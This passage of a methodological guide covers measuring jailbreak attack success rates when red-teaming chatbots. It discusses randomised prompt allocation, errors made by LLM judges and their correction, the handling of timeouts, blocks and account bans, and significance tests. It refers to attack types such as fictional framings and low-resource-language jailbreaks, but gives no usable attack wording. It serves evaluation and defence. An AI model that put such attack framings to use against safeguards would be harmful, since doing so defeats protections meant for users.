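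Scorers can still recognise a chatbot by its style. To check for this, the team can ask them to guess which of the five chatbots wrote each of 100 answers. Random guessing would get about 20 right, and more than 28 would suggest that scorers can recognise some of the chatbots. Scorers should also see the chatbots' answers in mixed order. If one person scores all of chatbot A's answers on Monday and all of B's on Friday, a gradual change in that person's strictness will look like a difference between A and B.

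Long conversations are tiring to compare side by side. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests an alternative for two models, in which both generate a response but the person sees and rates only one, chosen at random. A red team could similarly assign each chatbot's transcript for a given prompt to a different scorer at random.

Testers are harder to blind than scorers because anyone using a public website can see whose chatbot it is. Competitions can hide the models' names because they run the models on their own platforms. IMDA used codenames. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of names, which also prevents participants from telling each other which model is easy to break.

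### A procedure with a recorded seed

A computer's shuffle starts from a number called the *random seed*. Anyone who has the seed, the original list and the same software can reproduce the shuffle exactly and check that nobody rearranged it. The invented team, with 500 runs, five chatbots, five days and a crossed design, could proceed as follows:

1. Number the prompts in the pool, save the list and make no further changes to it.
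2. Choose the seed before running any code, for example from the next published lottery result, and record it with the software version.
3. Shuffle the 200 base prompts, take the first 100 and pick one framing at random for each.
4. Divide the 100 prompts at random into five daily sets of 20, and assign each prompt to a tester.
5. For each day, list all 100 combinations of prompt and chatbot, shuffle them, and assign each to one of the team's accounts on that chatbot.
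6. Give every run a random code, and keep the file that links codes to chatbots away from the scorers.
7. Repeat runs that fail for technical reasons at the end of the same day, and log every departure from the plan.
8. Shuffle the finished transcripts again before giving them to the scorers.

The team should not try several random seeds and keep the allocation it likes best, because randomisation is meant to remove that kind of personal choice. If it wants to rule out lopsided allocations, such as one tester getting all the self-harm prompts, it should write down the rule for rejecting them before the first shuffle.

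## Scoring the answers and analysing the differences

After its 500 runs, the hypothetical team still has to decide which answers count as successes for the attacker and whether the chatbots differ by more than chance would explain. A judge's mistakes or careless handling of missing answers can make two equally safe chatbots appear to differ in safety.

### How a judge's mistakes change the ASR

A judge can miss a real success or count a safe answer as one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts. If a chatbot's true rate is α, then

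expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the expected ASRs based on its labels are 46% and 60%. This implies a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Comparing the systems can therefore mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both, because it misses more successful attacks on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

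Judges' error rates sometimes differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study whose two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

When real failures are rare, false alarms can also hide a difference between chatbots. With the judge from the pilot example, which had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a chatbot with a true rate of 2% has an expected ASR of 6.7%, while one with half that true rate still has an expected ASR of 5.9%.

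### The same answers under different judges

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models judge the same 900 answers under the same written instructions. Each judge labelled every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 24.8% (gpt-oss-20b).

Llama 3.1 8B did even worse on 900 answers from another model. It labelled none of them compliant, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers, because most were refusals that any judge could recognise. Labelling every answer a refusal would have matched the reference about 72% of the time.

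The smaller judges mostly mislabelled compliance as evasion, and the framing of the prompt affected how often they did so. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 successes among the prompts with a fictional framing, and two of the small judges detected none. The instructions listed retreating into fiction as a sign of evasion, so these judges probably labelled the answers evasive because of the story and missed the harmful content in it. A team that used such a judge would conclude that fictional framings never work.

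Bin Safi suggests a free check: print how many answers received each label. If a judge labels 180 answers as evasions and none as compliance, it needs a closer look. The reference judge can also be wrong. Human raters put compliance in the first set at about 27%, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge on the same sample, though they rated only 99 answers.

Simple rules can also err the other way, by counting too many successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use languages with little training data in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when they matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers by a detailed rubric. Keyword matching usually counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it may count nonsense or a refusal in another language.

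Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that for some kinds of request, judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. It also reports that judges do little better than chance, but the researchers hand-labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. Judges would do better on a full set of answers, most of which are easy to score.

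### Correcting the rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the formula gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) = 50% for the first system and (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50% for the second, so the false gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

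To estimate the TPR and FPR, people have to score a separate sample of answers from each chatbot without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the team in the example instead averaged the error rates across the two systems, it would use a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23% for both. The corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure with real data, comparing two small models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at scoring Gemma's answers, with a TPR only about nine points above its FPR. The correction divides by this difference,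 so a small difference magnifies any error. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the human scores and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people score 200 of a chatbot's answers and count 20% as successes. The judge flags 24% of those 200 answers but only 22% of the chatbot's other answers, which suggests that the 200 were slightly worse than usual. The method therefore lowers the human figure by part of that difference, for example to 20% + 0.8 × (22% − 24%) = 18.4%. The multiplier, here 0.8, is smaller when the judge is worse, so a useless judge distorts the estimate very little. In the biology test, this method identified the right winner but put its lead at 15 points, which was too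 high.

#### How many answers people should score

Lee and colleagues give an approximate standard error for the corrected rate:

√( ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ) / (TPR − FPR).

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe answers and real successes in the hand-scored sample. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers from one chatbot, giving an ASR of 22%. People score another 200, of which 160 are safe and 40 are successes, and find that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The corrected rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Treating the judge's verdicts as error-free would give a standard error of 0.9 points. Using only the 200 human scores would give 2.8 points, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts add only a little precision here.

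The hypothetical team has only 100 answers per chatbot. At five minutes per answer, the figure used earlier, people can score all 500 in about 42 hours, and if they do, no correction is needed. The correction makes more sense for studies with thousands of answers.

When successes are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate the TPR. Researchers often respond by checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, which works only if they weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers. People check 50 flagged answers and find 40 real successes, then check 50 unflagged answers and find five. Without weighting, the judge seems to catch 40 of 45 successes, or 89%. But each flagged answer in the sample represents two answers in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 18. The full set contains about 80 + 90 = 170 successes, of which the judge caught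 47%. The weighted count also gives a true success rate of 17%, compared with the judge's ASR of 10%.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), automated scoring agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 answers, but it missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3. The researchers had balanced the samples for these two models between answers the system had flagged and answers it hadn't, so anyone using these miss rates to correct an attack success rate should first check whether they are weighted. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the researchers drew 100 random answers each. Attacks on those models rarely worked, so the samples probably contain too few successes to estimate the miss rate.

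All these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but in Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85% of one set of answers and 79% of another. Two people should therefore score each answer independently and settle disagreements under a written rule before they learn which chatbot wrote it.

### Refusals, blocks and missing answers

A run can end without a harmful answer for several reasons, and they don't all mean that the chatbot was safe. The team should count at least four outcomes separately:

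- a refusal, in which the chatbot answers and declines to help;
- a hard block, in which a filter stops the message or withdraws the answer;
- a timeout or other fault, in which no usable answer arrives;
- a ban, in which the company suspends the account and the team can't send its remaining prompts.

Refusals and hard blocks are both failures for the attacker if the study is about the product. Timeouts are missing results. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested small open models that people can run on their own computers. Many of the runs timed out:

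| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 73 | 73 |
| Timeouts | 31 | 18 |
| Successful attacks | 7 | 8 |
| Successes as a share of all prompts | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| Successes as a share of completed runs | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| Rate if every timeout hid a success | 52% | 36% |

Llama looks safer than Qwen if timeouts count as safe answers, but the order reverses if the researchers leave timeouts out, so the data don't show which model is safer. Leaving them out would be fair if timeouts occurred at random, but a full harmful answer is usually much longer than a refusal and therefore more likely to run out of time. The last row gives the worst case, which is improbable but shows how much the missing runs could affect the results.

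Empty answers are harder to classify. Two other models in the study, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, had no successful prompt injections in 94 attempts, but they often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues count these empty answers as safe but also report them as a separate kind of failure. They suspect that a safety mechanism stopped the models before they wrote anything, although a technical fault could have the same result. They also dropped four of their ten models from the jailbreak test because of unstable runs, so its results cover only the other six, which ran more reliably.

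The team should set one time limit for all the chatbots and rerun every prompt that times out the same number of times. It shouldn't rerun refusals, because that would give the attacker extra tries. If some runs are still missing, it can report the attack success rate twice, counting all the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. The missing runs don't affect the ranking of two chatbots if it stays the same when they all favour one chatbot and when they all favour the other.

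A team needs to decide in advance how to score the prompts left unsent when its account is banned. Suppose a company suspends the account after 60 of 100 prompts, and six of those 60 succeeded. Counting the 40 unsent prompts as refusals would give an attack success rate of 6%. If the team sent the prompts in random order, the 10% rate on the first 60 is a better estimate for the full set. In a study of attackers who have only one account, however, the ban is part of the product's protection, and the relevant result is six successes before suspension. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests, and the interrupted runs could have biased its sample.

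### Testing the differences

If every chatbot received the same prompts, the statistical test has to compare results prompt by prompt. *McNemar's test* does this for two chatbots. It ignores prompts on which both failed or neither did, since those don't show which is weaker, and checks whether the remaining failures are split more unevenly between the two than a 50/50 chance would plausibly produce.

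In the earlier invented example, 100 shared prompts gave ASRs of 40% for chatbot A and 30% for chatbot B. Seventeen prompts broke only A and seven broke only B. The usual formula squares the difference between these two counts and divides by their sum, (17 − 7)²/24 = 4.17, giving a p-value of 0.041. An exact calculation from coin-flip probabilities gives 0.064. Both methods are acceptable, but only the first gives a p-value below 0.05, so the team should choose between them before it sees any results.

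*Cochran's Q* extends the idea to three or more chatbots. Write *k* for the number of chatbots, *Gⱼ* for the number of prompts that broke chatbot *j*, and *Lᵢ* for the number of chatbots that prompt *i* broke. Then

Q = (*k* − 1) × ( *k* × ΣG*ⱼ*² − (ΣG*ⱼ*)² ) / ( *k* × ΣL*ᵢ* − ΣL*ᵢ*² ).

If the chatbots are equally vulnerable, Q will be about *k* − 1 on average. Suppose the team adds a chatbot C, which fails on 20 of the same prompts. Of the 100 prompts, 14 break all three chatbots, 13 break two, 22 break one and 51 break none. Q is then 2 × (3 × 2,900 − 8,100)/(270 − 200), or 17.1, with a p-value of about 0.0002. At least one chatbot differs from the others, but Q doesn't show which. Exact McNemar tests on each pair give:

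| Pair | Broke only the first | Broke only the second | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 7 | 0.064 |
| A and C | 23 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| B and C | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the budget calculation, gives 1.7%, and only the gap between A and C passes. The more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg* method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a third of 5%, the next with two thirds and the largest with the full 5%. The largest p-value that passes counts as significant, along with all smaller ones. Here the result is the same, since the second-smallest p-value, 0.041, is above its 3.3% threshold. With many comparisons, this method usually finds more differences, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences rather than the chance of any false alarm.

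#### When the data are less tidy

Cochran's Q needs a result from every chatbot for every prompt. If each of five chatbots is missing a random 5% of its results, the team would have to discard about 23% of its prompts. The tests above also assume that the prompts are unrelated, so they don't suit a study that uses several framings of each base prompt or tries each prompt several times.

A *mixed model* can handle these cases. In its simplest form, the log-odds that prompt *i* succeeds against chatbot *j* are

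β*ⱼ* + *uᵢ*,

where β*ⱼ* is the chatbot's vulnerability and *uᵢ* is how much easier or harder the prompt is than average. The model treats the *uᵢ* as random draws from a bell curve, which lets it use incomplete results and lets the conclusion extend to similar prompts. The team can add further terms for the base prompt, the tester or the day.

A report should give the predicted ASRs, not just β, because β describes only a prompt of average difficulty. For example, a β of −2 means a 12% chance of success on such a prompt. If prompts vary in difficulty as much as they did for Ford and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 1.74, the ASR over all prompts would be about 20%, because easy prompts raise the average more than hard ones lower it. The model fails for a chatbot with no successes, because the best-fitting β is then infinitely low.

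A simpler alternative is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws base prompts at random from the tested set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and keeps every result for each prompt drawn. It calculates the gap between the chatbots and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those gaps is an approximate confidence interval. Fiedler recommends resampling the hand-scored answers as well, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, used a similar method, resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the judge's error rates each time.

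### No detected difference does not mean equal safety

Gong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, asked five public chatbots 20 questions each about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The questions were ordinary ones a parent might ask, rather than attacks. Five reviewers checked whether anything in each answer, or any serious omission from it, could plausibly lead to harm.

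ChatGPT gave one unsafe answer (5%), Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek gave two each (10%), and Doubao gave three (15%). Cochran's Q was 1.667, with a p-value of 0.797. Gong and colleagues warn against concluding that the five chatbots are equally safe, because their study was too small to establish equivalence.

The study could not have found a significant difference between ChatGPT's one unsafe answer and Doubao's three, whichever questions they came from. McNemar's exact p-value would be 0.63 if all four answers were to different questions, and 0.50 if both chatbots answered one of the questions unsafely. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 1% to 24% for ChatGPT and from 5% to 36% for Doubao, so Doubao could be several times as risky as ChatGPT, or somewhat safer.

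The published Q of 1.667 is possible only if the ten unsafe answers came from four or five of the 20 questions. Half of these answers concerned a vaccine that protects against only one of the viruses that cause the disease. A slightly different set of questions might have produced far more unsafe answers, or hardly any.

The same 100 answers did show significant differences on all six readability measures. Every answer gets a readability score, while a rare yes-or-no outcome gives almost no information about the answers that pass. A red team can similarly gain some precision by grading severity on a scale, provided its scorers can apply the scale consistently.

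To support a claim of equal safety, a team has to decide how small a gap is unimportant, then show that the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside that margin. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, two chatbots are truly equal, and 12% of prompts break only one of them. The team would need about 410 shared prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a 90% interval, the usual choice for this test. With 20 prompts, it would have no realistic chance of doing so.

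### What the report must contain

Readers need to be able to trace the prompts from the initial pool to the final table. Gong and colleagues, who used CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbot health advice, report that they started with 76 candidate questions and kept 20 after removing duplicates and questions that were too narrow or applied only in some places. Jaiswal and colleagues' results table is harder to follow, because one row lists 73 prompts for a model, no completed answers and 12 timeouts, which leaves 61 prompts unexplained.

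The invented team's account might read as follows. The team collected 640 prompts and merged 40 duplicates, which left 600 prompts built from 200 base prompts. It used a published random seed to draw 100 base prompts and one framing for each. Two readers rejected four of the 100 as harmless, and the team replaced them with the next four on the shuffled list. It sent each prompt once to each chatbot between 1 and 5 June 2026 and repeated 12 runs after technical faults. Three results were still missing, all from chatbot D. The team didn't screen prompts by their results. If it had, it would also have to report the pilot chatbot, the rule for passing and the number of prompts that failed.

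Studies should describe their scoring just as specifically. Bin Safi lists eight items to publish, including the exact judge model, its full instructions, the number of answers with each label, and how often the judge's verdicts on the same answer differ. In Bin Safi's own test, the reference judge's three verdicts differed for 12.1% of the first 900 answers, but the overall compliance rate changed by only 0.4 points between rounds. Repeated scoring therefore matters little for the overall rate across 900 answers, but it could matter a lot for a group of ten.

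A public report doesn't have to include usable attack wording. Bin Safi released the labels, instructions and item numbers but withheld the answers. A team can also publish a *hash* of its prompt list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. Someone who later gets access to the prompts can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

#### Fixing the analysis in advance

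*Preregistration* means depositing a dated plan in a public archive before the results are known. The plan should name the main comparison, the rule for a harmful answer, the treatment of blocks and missing runs, the test and the correction for multiple comparisons. Without such a plan, a team that wants a significant gap between A and B can report the version of McNemar's test that gives p = 0.041 without readers knowing that another version gives p = 0.064.

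Scoring rules leave even more room for choice. Some chatbots respond to a request for help with a crime by explaining how to protect against it. When Bin Safi decided, after labelling had begun, to count such replies as evasions instead of refusals, the share of non-refusals rose by 8.9 points. Together with other late decisions, this change raised the share by 16.3 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%. The compliance rate barely changed, so these decisions would have affected a study that counted every non-refusal much more than one that counted only real compliance.

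A team with an analysis plan can still explore its data. If the team notices afterwards that chatbot B fails mostly on self-harm requests, it should report the pattern, say that the plan didn't include this analysis, and suggest testing the pattern on new prompts.

### Wording the claims

The wording of a result should match the evidence for it. In the invented comparison of A and C, a claim about the tested prompts needs only reliable scoring:

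"Chatbot A gave a harmful answer to 40 of the 100 prompts in this test, and chatbot C to 20. Each prompt was tried once."

A claim about the pool also needs random selection and a measure of uncertainty:

"Across the pool of 600 prompts, A's attack success rate is an estimated 20 percentage points higher than C's (95% confidence interval 11 to 29)."

A claim about the wider population also has to state what it assumes about the requests that matter:

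If English-speaking users' requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm resemble those in the pool, chatbot A is probably more likely than chatbot C to give harmful answers. The pool contains no requests in other languages, and the study did not measure how common each kind of request is.
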